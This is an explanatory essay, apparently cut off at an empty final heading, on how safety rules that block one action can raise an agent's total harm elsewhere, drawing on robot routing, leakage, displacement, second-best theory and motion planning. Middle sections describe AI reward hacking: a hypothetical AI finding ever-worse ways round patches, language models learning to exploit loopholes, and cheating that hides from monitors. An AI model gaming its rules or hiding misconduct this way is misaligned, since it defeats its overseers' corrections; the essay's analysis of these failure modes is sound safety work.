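# When local safety constraints increase an agent's total footprint elsewhere

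## What it means for a local rule to raise total harm

A local safety constraint is a rule that forbids or limits particular actions, places or steps, as when a city closes a street to lorries, a government stops logging in one forest, or an engineer bars a robot from a room. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a robot, program, driver or firm. When a rule restricts one way of reaching that goal, the agent normally keeps the goal and looks for another way. If the alternative causes more harm than the rule removed, total harm rises even though the agent obeys the rule. Climate economists and conservation scientists call this shift in harm leakage, and criminologists call it displacement. It can also happen with software that plans routes, learns from rewards or carries out tasks for a user.

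### A robot and a closed hallway

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has software that minimises only travel time. The robot can take three routes to the same desk. The unit of harm is arbitrary and could stand for expected collisions.

| Route | Time | Harm in the hallway | Harm elsewhere | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 12 minutes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
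| C | 15 minutes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot takes A. People who work along the hallway complain, and the building manager closes it to the robot. The manager may have expected it to take C instead. But B takes 12 minutes and C takes 15, so the robot chooses B. Harm in the hallway falls from 2 to 0, but harm elsewhere rises from 1 to 5, so the total rises from 3 to 5. Someone who read only the hallway's incident log would think the closure had completely succeeded.

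This kind of outcome doesn't require a malfunction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces it to an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment and implicitly gives no weight to the rest. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalize the robot for breaking it, but there may be far too many kinds of "vase" to list. In the office, the manager has listed the hallway but not whatever stands along route B.

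### The general form

Let $S$ be the set of actions open to the agent, and let $U(a)$ be how well action $a$ serves its goal. The total footprint $F(a)$ is all the harm or risk the agent causes by taking $a$, whether or not the constraint covers it, on one stated measure. The agent picks the action in $S$ with the highest $U$. For the robot, $U$ is minus the travel time, and $F$ does not affect its choice.

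A constraint replaces $S$ with a smaller set $S'$. Every action in $S'$ was already available before, so

$$\max_{a \in S'} U(a) \le \max_{a \in S} U(a).$$

The agent can only lose or break even on its own objective, and the robot loses two minutes. No such inequality holds for $F$, because the agent does not choose options by $F$. Let $a$ be the old choice and $a'$ the substitute, meaning the permitted option the agent takes once its first choice is forbidden. Then $F(a') - F(a)$ can be negative, zero or positive, and knowing that $S'$ is smaller than $S$ does not determine the sign. The sign depends on whether the options that serve the agent next best are also the more harmful ones.

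An agent may not take a safe action even when one is available. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents built on language models, separates tasks in which at least one action both delivers what the user asked for and avoids the risk in question from tasks in which no such action exists. The robot's task is of the first kind if one unit of harm counts as acceptable, since C was available. The robot still takes B because nothing in its objective favours C.

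A manager who steered the robot by hand to minimise harm would choose C whether or not the hallway was open. Closing the hallway raises total harm only because the robot makes the choice instead, and it has a different objective. Mathematicians call this a leader-follower or bilevel problem. *Dependence of Bilevel Programming on Irrelevant Data* (Dempe and Lohse, 2011) sets out a version in which the leader chooses $x$, the follower responds with whatever $y$ minimises its own cost $f(x,y)$ within its constraints, and the leader tries to minimise a separate function $F(x,y)$ given that response.

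Adding a constraint that does not bind at the optimum of a one-level problem leaves that optimum in place, but Macal and Hurter (1997), in *Dependence of Bilevel Mathematical Programs on Irrelevant Constraints*, showed that this generally fails for two-level problems such as these. In the robot example, while B is permitted, the manager does best to leave the hallway open, for a total of 3 rather than the 5 that would result from closing it. If B is forbidden, closing the hallway becomes the better policy, with a total of 1 rather than 3, even though the robot was not using B when the hallway was open. Dempe and Lohse found that the old solution may not remain even a local optimum unless the follower's response meets a continuity condition, which roughly requires that a small change by the leader always leaves the follower an optimal response close to its old one. So a rule's effect on the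 footprint depends on the other rules in force, including some that appear to have no effect.

### Choices over many steps

A real robot makes thousands of small decisions, and the standard way to model them is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines this process by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward (a number for each action in each state), and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in every state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Here that expected sum takes the place of $U$, and policies take the place of single actions.

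The reward can hold very little information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes goal-conditioned processes, in which the simplest reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. Two policies that reach the goal at the same time then get the same reward, whatever damage each caused on the way.

Designers usually add safety through a constrained Markov decision process, which attaches one or more cost functions to the model and limits the expected total of each. The agent takes the highest-reward policy from the feasible set, which contains the policies that meet every limit. A harm without its own cost function gets no more weight than it did before. If hallway harm is the only cost and its limit is zero, the optimal policy is route B.

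Softer versions of the rule have the same gap. Suppose the manager tolerates an average of one unit of hallway harm per delivery. Optimal policies under such limits sometimes have to randomise, and here the robot would take routes A and B half the time each. It would average 11 minutes, 1 unit of harm in the hallway and 3 elsewhere, for a total of 4, which is half the increase that the strict rule causes. Or suppose the manager adds a penalty of $\lambda$ minutes per unit of hallway harm, as many of the algorithms that Kushwaha and colleagues review do internally. Route A then counts as $10 + 2\lambda$ minutes and route B still counts as 12, so the robot switches to B once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

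The survey's linear-programming treatment describes a policy by the share of discounted time the agent spends on each state-action pair. These shares sum to one, so a constraint that reduces the agent's time in the hallway must increase its time elsewhere. Total harm falls only if the agent spends that time where it does less damage on average, such as at a charging dock.

All this assumes that something adapts to the rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its price, but a rock blocking a pipe will not respond if the pipe is widened. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, though designers who knew of the change would have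 built a different thermostat. Under this definition, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not.

The same goes for many learned policies, which stay frozen after training. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the policy is fixed, which the agent can adapt to, from those made after. A robot that replans at the barrier will switch to B on the first day, but one with a frozen policy may stop there. It will switch to B only after the next round of training, so a trial of the closure on the frozen robot would miss the switch.

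### The displacement ratio

A constraint raises total harm when its displacement ratio, the harm added elsewhere divided by the harm removed where the constraint applies, is greater than 1. For the robot, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If $R$ is the harm removed and $D$ is the ratio, the total changes by $R(D-1)$, which for the robot is an increase of 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 units. Because the change also depends on $R$, a ratio of 5 on a trivial reduction may matter less than a ratio of 1.1 on a large one.

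Climate economists have used this measure, which they call carbon leakage, for decades. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, defines it as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the fall inside those countries. A constraint that lowers harm locally has three possible outcomes, depending on this ratio.

**Partial displacement** means a ratio between 0 and 1. The constraint reduces total harm, but by less than it reduces local harm. According to an analysis cited in *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025), the US government's protection of old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest cut the annual harvest there by about 2.1 billion board-feet and led to an extra 1.7 billion elsewhere in North America, a ratio of about 0.8 when measured in timber.

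**Full displacement** is a ratio of 1, meaning that harm moves elsewhere and the total doesn't change. In *Overlapping Climate Policies*, Ritz (2021) gives a hypothetical case in which a Dutch carbon price on power generation cuts domestic demand for emissions by one tonne. Dutch buyers then import more electricity, which raises demand for emissions by one tonne in other countries in the European carbon market. The leakage rate is 100%, so the policy has no climate benefit.

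A net increase requires a ratio above 1 (100%), and there is little climate evidence of one. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, modelled energy-intensive firms that compete strategically and have economies of scale, and got leakage rates from 25% to 130%, depending on the assumptions. The IPCC compared these rates with those from other models, whose central estimates were near 11%, and thought the high figures unlikely in practice. All of these rates are model outputs. The industries that can move abroad produce only 15 to 20% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide, transport costs and local market conditions favour staying, and governments tend to exempt or protect the firms most likely to leave.

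The ratio can also be negative. Criminologists use the term "diffusion of benefits" when crime falls in places or categories that a police operation did not target. Across 102 studies, 26% of 572 checks for spillovers showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion, according to figures from Guerette and Bowers (2009) reproduced by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Those percentages measure how often each effect appeared, not its size, but they are a good reason not to assume that every rule causes displacement.

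A ratio also needs a real reduction in its denominator. The index in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* counts a rise in nearby crime as displacement only if crime fell in the target area, because otherwise the rise presumably has some other cause.

### Which harms, over what area, for how long

A constraint's ratio depends on the unit used to measure harm. Balmford and colleagues compare two hypothetical projects that each return 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature, one on Brazilian soy fields and the other on British arable land. They assume that farmers elsewhere make up all the lost production, so the ratio measured in crops is 1 for both projects. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the work, the gain to species in Brazil could be about five times the damage abroad, whereas the British project could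 do five times more damage abroad than good at home, because the replacement crops would come from countries richer in species. Measured in expected extinctions, the ratios would therefore be about 0.2 and 5. The analysis is exploratory, and the exact multiples deserve little weight, but it implies that the figure of 0.8 for American timber doesn't show what happened to wildlife.

Crime counts have the same weakness. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* gives the example of a response that prevents 100 crimes in the target area and adds 50 in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. That figure is a fair measure of the benefit if the crimes are equally harmful. If the 100 were petty thefts and the 50 are robberies, the ratio of added to prevented crimes is still 0.5, which hides what the guide calls malign displacement. The ratio would also hide a shift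 towards more vulnerable victims.

Adding harms across people is harder still. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) takes the sum over individuals as the most straightforward total but considers its problems. With a simple sum, enough moderate headaches outweigh one premature death if each headache counts as any harm. The total also depends on the baseline. If a surgeon refuses to kill one healthy person to save several dying patients, the refusal harms nobody if the baseline is each patient's present health. Saying that a footprint rose therefore requires a stated measure and baseline.

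The area over which harm is counted often depends on who reports to whom. Balmford and colleagues blame the neglect of leakage partly on targets that stop at a project's or a country's border, since nobody then has to count what happens beyond it. In their survey of 100 people who manage tropical conservation projects, 37% had not heard of leakage. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that AI regulation has the same problem when it targets particular uses or sectors, because harm appears to fall in the regulated domain while it grows outside, and the result is mistaken for partial success.

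The period a study covers is also a boundary. *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry* defines leakage as an effect on carbon storage "at another place or time", and when a logging ban works through prices, the extra felling may come only after a delay. A short study would then underestimate the ratio. A short study can also overestimate it. Suppose the harm on the robot's route B drops from 5 to 2 after a month, as staff learn to expect it there. With the same number of deliveries each month, the ratio is 2 for the first month and 0.5 for every month after that. Over the whole year the ratio is 15/24, or about 0.6, so the closure lowers total harm for the year even though it raised it in the first month.

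## Why a blocked agent takes the next-best option, and when that option is worse

When closing a hallway moves a robot's harm to another route, the building manager can close that route too, and then the next one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, call what tends to follow the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers the field, sets out the argument.

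A program ranks its options by some criterion, and option $X$ ranks first. The designers dislike $X$, so they add a penalty for a category of actions that they think covers it. The rest of the criterion is unchanged, so the features that made $X$ score well still count. Options similar to $X$ share most of those features, so the new top option is often one that resembles $X$ but falls just outside the category. The program can reach this result simply by ranking the remaining options, without searching for gaps in the rule.

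Arbital describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness, defined over states of the brain. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When its programmers give it more computing power, it considers a wider range of options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. A slightly more capable version plans to use cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new drug that isn't on the list. They penalise all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After a patch against persuasion, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. Once it is so capable that the programmers can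 no longer edit it, it considers altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

In round $i$, the AI maximises $U_i$ and settles on $X_i$. The programmers add a penalty term $P_i$, which makes the objective $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$, and the AI behaves acceptably for a while. When its options next expand, it settles on $X_{i+1}$, which differs from $X_i$ by about as much as is needed to avoid $P_i$.

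The last outcome is far worse than the first, but the patches probably didn't cause that. An AI without patches would also have come across brain alteration, and would have preferred it to heroin if it produced more happiness by the AI's measure. The patches instead did damage by removing the visible symptoms while the programmers could still have changed the goal.

Arbital limits the argument to agents that search for whatever serves a goal, in domains too rich for anyone to list every near neighbour of $X$, where the designers have no exact definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe is too simple, because a designer who bars a program from the centre square can check that none of the other eight works like the centre. Chess is far richer, but its rules define winning exactly, so a good chess program doesn't need a series of patches against bad moves.

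A commenter objected that no reasonable person would build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad solutions one by one, because the design is plainly hopeless. The article's author replied that the problem affects anything that maximises over a rich space. The author expected that the commenter's preferred alternative, agents that act on human approval, would also end up maximising over such a space.

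Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built something close to the cycle of patches. They trained a language model to write strategies for people and firms subject to rules, such as an air traveller who wants the lowest fare, and used a second model to simulate and score the results. Whenever the first model exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it and gave no reward to later strategies that broke that rule. In 32 environments based on real regulations with later amendments removed, the model found loopholes matching 61% of those amendments. The researchers extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, as expected when new rules only remove options, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. Later strategies often used the old mechanism, reworded to fit the new rule. The study counted loopholes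 in a simulation, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't give a displacement ratio.

### Learning the general point of the patches

Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so the owner forbids breaking blue vases, and later red ones. By then a human cleaner would have understood that the owner wants no broken vases. An agent that treated each ban as an example of a wider rule might reach the same conclusion, and the owner could stop without having to forbid every colour.

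This is a smaller leap than it may seem, because even the first patch requires the robot to generalise enough to recognise white vases in any room and any light. But the agent's learning method must also favour the intended rule. "Break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours, which helps if the method prefers simple rules. In other cases the unwanted rule is simpler. If a person presses a button to reward the agent, "make the person press the button" may fit the record of rewards better than any description of good work.

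The Arbital article is pessimistic about learning from examples. "Poisonous" is a single word to a person, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, and the boundary of "low-value" is probably at least as hard to convey, according to the article. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is more hopeful. It proposes training a separate reward model on users' feedback to predict what they want, then rewarding the agent according to those predictions. This approach assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and it requires feedback to continue while the agent trains. In an Atari experiment that the paper reproduces, an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned a rising predicted score while its real game score collapsed. To prevent a harm that has never happened, the model must also judge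 situations that the agent has never visited, so patches written only after accidents won't be enough.

An agent that has learned the general rule must also have a reason to follow it. Liu and colleagues trained models only on the real regulations and tested them on invented ones. The best of these models found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the invented regulations. Training under a long series of patches had taught the first group how to get around rules in general, because that earned reward.

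### The theory of the second best

A cook who plans a chocolate cake and then finds that there is no chocolate shouldn't follow the rest of the recipe as closely as possible. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz 2025) uses this example to illustrate a related theorem about partial corrections, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An efficient economy meets a long list of conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition can't hold, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable" (quoted in Wiens 2019, *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*).

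Let $W(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be welfare as a function of the quantities of $n$ goods, and let $G(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$ describe what the economy can produce. Write $W_i$ and $G_i$ for the effect on each function of a little more of good $i$. At the best attainable point, the rate at which people would trade any good for good $n$ equals the rate at which producers can convert one into the other:

$$\frac{W_i}{W_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n}.$$

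Suppose a monopoly or a tax holds the first of these conditions at the wrong level, so that $W_1/W_n = k\,G_1/G_n$ with $k \neq 1$. When we solve the problem again with this constraint, every other condition gains a correction factor on its right-hand side. The factor depends on how the goods interact and generally doesn't equal 1. A government that restores the original condition for good 2 will therefore usually miss the best result still available, and may do worse than if it had left good 2 alone.

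Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises the tariff example from the original article. A small country makes good X and imports Y and Z, with a tariff on Z that it can't change. The best tariff on Y is zero only by coincidence, even though free trade in Y looks like an improvement. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on it lies between zero and the tariff on Z. Removing the tariff on Y would draw buyers away from X, which they buy too much of, but also away from Z, which they buy too little of. The tariff on Y should be higher than the one on Z if people consume Y together with X, and the country should subsidise Y if people consume it together with Z.

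Closing the robot's hallway has the same structure, since it corrects for one kind of harm and leaves the others free.

Lipsey, in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), calls the theorem a purely negative result, meaning that fixing one market while others remain distorted may raise welfare or lower it. It doesn't imply that such corrections usually fail. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem concerns the ratios between interacting quantities and doesn't show that moving closer to an ideal is generally a mistake. Correcting one part of an economy can't disturb another part that has no connection to it, though Lipsey knows of few demonstrated cases of such unconnected parts. In an office, the robot's need to reach the desk connects all the routes.

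Lipsey also considers a policymaker who doesn't know which direction would be an improvement. If welfare follows a curve that bends downwards, a small step in the right direction gains less than an equal step in the wrong direction loses. With even odds the expected result is a loss, so Lipsey concludes that it is better to do nothing. The economist Ng, whom Lipsey is answering, would instead apply the rules of the ideal economy, but Lipsey replies that Ng's proof holds only if the economy was fully efficient to begin with. Unlike this policymaker, people who ban something usually know that the option they are banning does harm, so the odds are no longer even.

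### When to expect a worse substitute

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a building with five routes to each desk.

| Route | Harm in the hallway | Harm elsewhere | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The average total is 7. The robot has been using route 5, and a manager who has measured total harm forbids it. If the robot's preferences have nothing to do with harm, its substitute is equally likely to be any of the other four routes. Their average is 6.5, so expected harm falls by 2.5. More generally, if $n$ options have average harm $\mu$ and the rule removes an option $X$ with harm $F(X)$, the expected change is

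$$-\frac{n}{n-1}\,\bigl(F(X) - \mu\bigr).$$

Banning an option reduces expected total harm whenever that option's total harm is above average. An individual ban can still backfire, but a policy of banning such options should reduce harm over many cases.

The nearest unblocked strategy weakens this argument without reversing it. Substitutes resemble the options they replace, so they probably share some of the excess harm. If there are many options and the substitute keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the excess, its expected harm is $\mu + \rho(F(X) - \mu)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, banning an option with a harm of 9 leads to an expected harm of 8. With $\rho = 1$, the ban achieves nothing. Similarity can therefore explain why a ban is useless, but a ban would raise total harm only if something else made the substitutes worse on average than the option they replace.

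One possibility is that the rule-maker looked only at local harm. Suppose the robot had been using route 1 instead, and the manager banned it for having the worst record in the hallway. The other routes' totals average 7.5, so the ban would raise the expected total from 5 to 7.5. But a ban based only on local harm doesn't always raise the total. If harm elsewhere were 5 on every route, route 1 would have a total of 9 and the others would average 6.5, so the same ban would lower the expected total by 2.5. The ban raises the total in the first case because each unit of harm that a route in the table avoids in the hallway comes with two more elsewhere.

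The substitute may also take longer. If the agent minimises time, a ban can only slow it down, which gives any harm that builds up by the minute more time to accumulate. A detour can therefore be less harmful per minute but more harmful overall. If the old route took 10 minutes at 0.6 units of harm per minute, and the detour takes 14 minutes at 0.5, total harm rises from 6 units to 7.

Harm that is harder to see can go uncorrected for longer. A fault that causes 3 units of harm a month and is found after one month does less damage than one that causes 1 unit a month and stays hidden for six. Rules can favour hidden harm. In the model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), for example, penalising the cheating that a monitor detects leaves the reward for undetected cheating in place.

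This all assumes that the agent has to finish the job. A stop option, meaning a permitted way to leave the task unfinished and report back, gives it an alternative to the bad substitutes. In the example where the manager bans route 1, suppose the robot can leave parcels at the front desk without harming anyone. If it leaves more than a third of its parcels there and delivers the rest by the other routes, the expected total falls below the original 5. The robot will use the option only if its objective sets a low enough penalty for an unfinished delivery. If failure counts as infinitely bad, it will take even route 5 before it leaves a parcel at the desk. Language-model agents face the same choice when a system refuses one of their actions.

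### Blocks and penalties

The happiness example used penalties of 100 points, and an AI that expected to gain 150 points from heroin would have accepted the loss. Leike and colleagues argue for hard blocks because later rewards can compensate for a large negative reward, whereas no reward makes a blocked action available. They have in mind outcomes so bad that an agent should avoid them altogether, such as a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. Errors in the agent's model of the world could make penalties even less reliable, since the agent might accept one for a reward that never arrives.

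Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add that a fixed penalty sets an exchange rate between harm and performance but does not control the resulting level of harm. Sometimes no penalty gives the level the designer wants. Suppose a system chooses an angle $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees, its task cost is $\cos x$ and its harm is $\sin x$, which must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted choice is 30 degrees. If the limit is replaced with a penalty of $c$ per unit of harm, the system minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$. When $c$ is below 1, it chooses 90 degrees, where harm is at its maximum. When $c$ is above 1, it chooses 0 degrees, where harm is zero but the task cost is at its maximum, and no value of $c$ makes it choose 30 degrees. In convex problems, where the curves bend the other way, the right penalty does lead to the best permitted choice. Ramirez and colleagues also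 accept that penalties suit goals that are open to compromise.

Neither tool handles options the designer didn't foresee. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that blocking places an extra burden on people to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. Heavier penalties don't remove that burden. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical loopholes. Arbital recommends allowing the agent to use only strategies that people have approved. This protects against unforeseen options, but it also rules out harmless ones that nobody has approved yet.

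A block has a further disadvantage when substitutes are harmful, because it doesn't limit what the agent will do instead. In the first office, a penalty of 5 minutes per unit of hallway harm would make the hallway route count as 20 minutes instead of 10, so the robot would never choose another route that takes more than 20. If the manager closes the hallway and the only other route takes an hour, the robot will spend an hour among people on that route for every parcel. A block makes sense when the forbidden act is worse than anything the agent might do in its place. If some of the substitutes are worse, a penalty at least lets the agent return to the original option when the alternative takes very long, though it will do so to save time, not for safety.

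## Longer routes and accumulated risk in motion planning

A robot that takes an hour-long detour to avoid one hallway has a small risk, at every moment of the detour, of hitting someone. Motion planning, the branch of engineering that deals with computing paths for robots and other vehicles, has methods for adding up these risks and limiting the total.

A motion planner searches a map for the path from start to goal that minimizes some quantity, usually length, time or energy. It treats obstacles and keep-out zones, such as a no-fly zone around an airport, as regions the path may not enter. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) points out that the optimal path typically runs right up against the boundaries of these regions, leaving no margin for error. In the paper's example, a small automated aircraft carries a passenger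 from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, past a no-fly zone and a storm. The shortest path passes close to both, so a slight disturbance could push the aircraft into either. A wider margin lowers the risk but lengthens the path, and it rarely eliminates the risk, because a big enough gust is always possible. The passenger therefore sets a limit, called a chance constraint, on the probability of entering the no-fly zone or the storm, such as 0.001%.

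A chance constraint can limit risk at each moment of a trip or over the whole trip. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, explain the difference with a racing car. Individual constraints limit the probability that the car hits a wall at each instant, while a joint constraint limits the probability that it crashes anywhere between start and finish. Individual constraints are easier to compute with, but a joint constraint is closer to what the operator cares about.

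### A limit on each step

Let a path have $n$ steps, and let $p_i$ be the probability of a collision at step $i$, given that the robot has reached that step safely. The robot finishes safely only if it gets through every step, so the total probability of a collision is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

Suppose a robot's shortest route to a desk has 40 steps. Of these, 36 cross open floor, with a risk of 0.0001 each, and 4 pass a busy doorway, with a risk of 0.002 each. The total risk is $1 - 0.9999^{36} \times 0.998^{4}$, or about 1.15%. A safety engineer then caps the risk at 0.001 per step, which forbids the doorway. The shortest permitted route goes round the building in 200 steps, with a risk of 0.0001 each, and its total risk is $1 - 0.9999^{200}$, or about 1.98%.

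| Route | Steps | Highest risk in any step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the doorway | 40 | 0.002 | 1.15% |
| Round the building | 200 | 0.0001 | 1.98% |

With the cap, the risk at the robot's most dangerous moment is 20 times lower, but the trip is about 70% more likely to end in a collision. The cap removed about 0.8 percentage points of risk at the doorway and added about 1.6 elsewhere, so the displacement ratio is about 2.

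When the risks are this small, the total risk is close to the number of steps multiplied by the average risk per step. The doorway route averages 0.00029 per step, which is 2.9 times the detour's average, so the detour lowers the total only if it is less than 2.9 times as long as the doorway route. Under the exact formula, the break-even length is just above 116 steps. If there had been a permitted detour of 100 steps, the same cap would have cut the total to about 1.0%.

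The cap also limits the risk of the whole trip, but that limit loosens as the trip gets longer. If every step carries the maximum permitted risk of 0.001, a 40-step path has a total risk of 3.9% and a 200-step path has one of 18%. The routes the cap permits also depend on how finely the planner divides time. If it splits every step into four, each doorway step becomes four steps with a risk of about 0.0005, and the cap permits the route it previously forbade.

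A long detour may also become more dangerous as it goes on. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how a robot's uncertainty about its position can build up during a trip until the robot can't locate itself on its map. If that uncertainty raises the risk of each later step, the detour becomes the worse choice before it reaches 116 steps.

### A limit on the whole path

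The direct remedy is to limit $P$ itself. A joint limit of 1.5% permits the doorway route but rules out the detour. A limit of 1% rules out both, so the planner must find another route or report that there isn't one.

Joint limits are hard to compute, because the robot's possible positions at all the steps have to enter a single calculation. Many planners avoid this with Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The planner gives each step its own limit $\delta_i$ and makes sure that

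$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \le \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the limit for the whole path. The total risk then can't exceed $\Delta$, however the collisions at different steps are related. These are step-wise limits again, but their sum is fixed, so a longer path has to make do with less risk per step.

Ono and Williams note that an earlier method of this kind divided the risk limit equally among the steps. In the doorway example, a limit of 1.5% divided over 40 steps allows a risk of 0.000375 per step, which rules out the doorway. Divided over 200 steps, it allows 0.000075, which rules out the detour too. The robot would have no route, although the doorway route meets the joint limit.

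Risk allocation solves this by dividing $\Delta$ among the steps and allowing more risk where it gains the most. In the example, the planner can allow a risk of 0.002 for each doorway step and 0.0001 for each of the others, for a total of 1.16%, within the permitted 1.5%. In the paper that introduced the idea, Ono and Williams observe that a race car can turn a corner faster by taking a more challenging path. The driver gains more by accepting risk there than by driving close to the wall on a straight.

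The algorithm starts by dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps. It converts each share into a safety margin, with smaller shares giving wider margins, and finds the best path by the planner's objective that respects all the margins. Where the path has room to spare, the algorithm takes back part of the unused risk. It divides this among the steps where the path is right at its margin, then plans again. The path can't get worse from one round to the next, because the previous path is still permitted.

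Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 randomly generated control problems with a joint limit of 5%, where the goal was to minimize total control effort. They compared it with an older method that uses a very conservative ellipsoidal bound, and with particle control, which uses random samples.

| Method | Average cost | Actual probability of failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 3.8% | 0.33 seconds |
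| Ellipsoidal bound | 0.350 | under 0.001% | 0.05 seconds |
| Particle control | 0.096 | 2.8% | 212 seconds |

The ellipsoidal method produced a plan with almost four times the cost because it used hardly any of the permitted risk. The figures also show that a joint limit doesn't minimise risk. A planner that minimises cost will use the permitted risk whenever doing so lowers the cost. If the office had a 60-step route with a total risk of 0.6%, a robot under a 1.5% limit would still go past the doorway, because that route is shorter.

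Obstacles complicate the calculation because a vehicle can pass each one on either side, and small improvements to a path won't move it from one side to the other. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, handled this with branch and bound, a search that divides a problem into cases and discards those that can't beat the best solution so far. They also developed a faster version that returns a nearly optimal path and a bound on how far it is from the best one. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the basic approach, replacing a joint constraint with individual ones by the same inequality. A joint limit on the risk of one trip does not limit the combined risk of many vehicles that share a network.

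### Why adding up the steps can mislead

Boole's sum never underestimates the chance of a collision, but it can greatly overestimate it. A robot that has drifted left as it passes a pillar will probably be too close at several waypoints in a row. The first collision would stop the robot, so there can be at most one, but the sum counts the risk again at every waypoint. Multiplying the chances of safety at each waypoint, as if they were independent, gives almost the same error.

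Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, showed that adding waypoints inflates the estimated risk of a path. In their model, every point on a path carries at least some small risk $\varepsilon$, so the sum over $k$ waypoints is at least $k\varepsilon$ and grows without limit as $k$ increases. The estimate that assumes independence tends to 1. With enough waypoints, a planner that uses either estimate will reject every path, however safe. With few waypoints, the path may pass very close to an obstacle between two of them.

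The errors are also large in practice. In one simulated setting, the true collision probability averaged 1.01%. The sum gave 22.67%, and the product that assumes independence gave 20.35%. A product that estimates the risk at each waypoint given that the robot survived the one before gave 2.04%. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) also criticizes a planner built on Boole's inequality for neglecting the correlations between steps.

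The comparison between the doorway and the detour avoids this error only because each $p_i$ there is conditional on the robot having arrived safely. If an engineer used unconditional risks in the formula, both totals would probably be too high. The longer route's total could be inflated more, since it has more steps to count twice, and the engineer might then reject a detour that was actually safer.

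Overestimating risk can also lengthen a robot's route. A planner that overestimates a path's risk by a factor of 20 will keep the robot further from obstacles than necessary, or find no path at all. Janson and colleagues expect the extra distance to be modest in many cases, because under the bell-shaped errors in their model, a robot that is already fairly safe becomes much safer by moving only slightly further away. The detour can be drastic when the wider margin closes a gap completely, because the robot must then go round the other side.

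Their own method simulates a robot following the planned path under random disturbances and counts how often it collides. It pushes the simulated robot towards obstacles and corrects for this in the statistics, so a few thousand runs are enough. The planner then enlarges all the obstacles by the same factor if the collision probability is above the target, or shrinks them if it is below, and plans again.

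Planning with a wider margin around every obstacle usually produces a safer path, but the risk of collision can change abruptly when a gap closes and the planner switches to another route. In one example from Janson and colleagues, the risk fell from 1.5% to 0.3% after such a switch. They also allow for abrupt increases, in which a wider margin produces a path with a higher probability of collision.

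### The freezing robot

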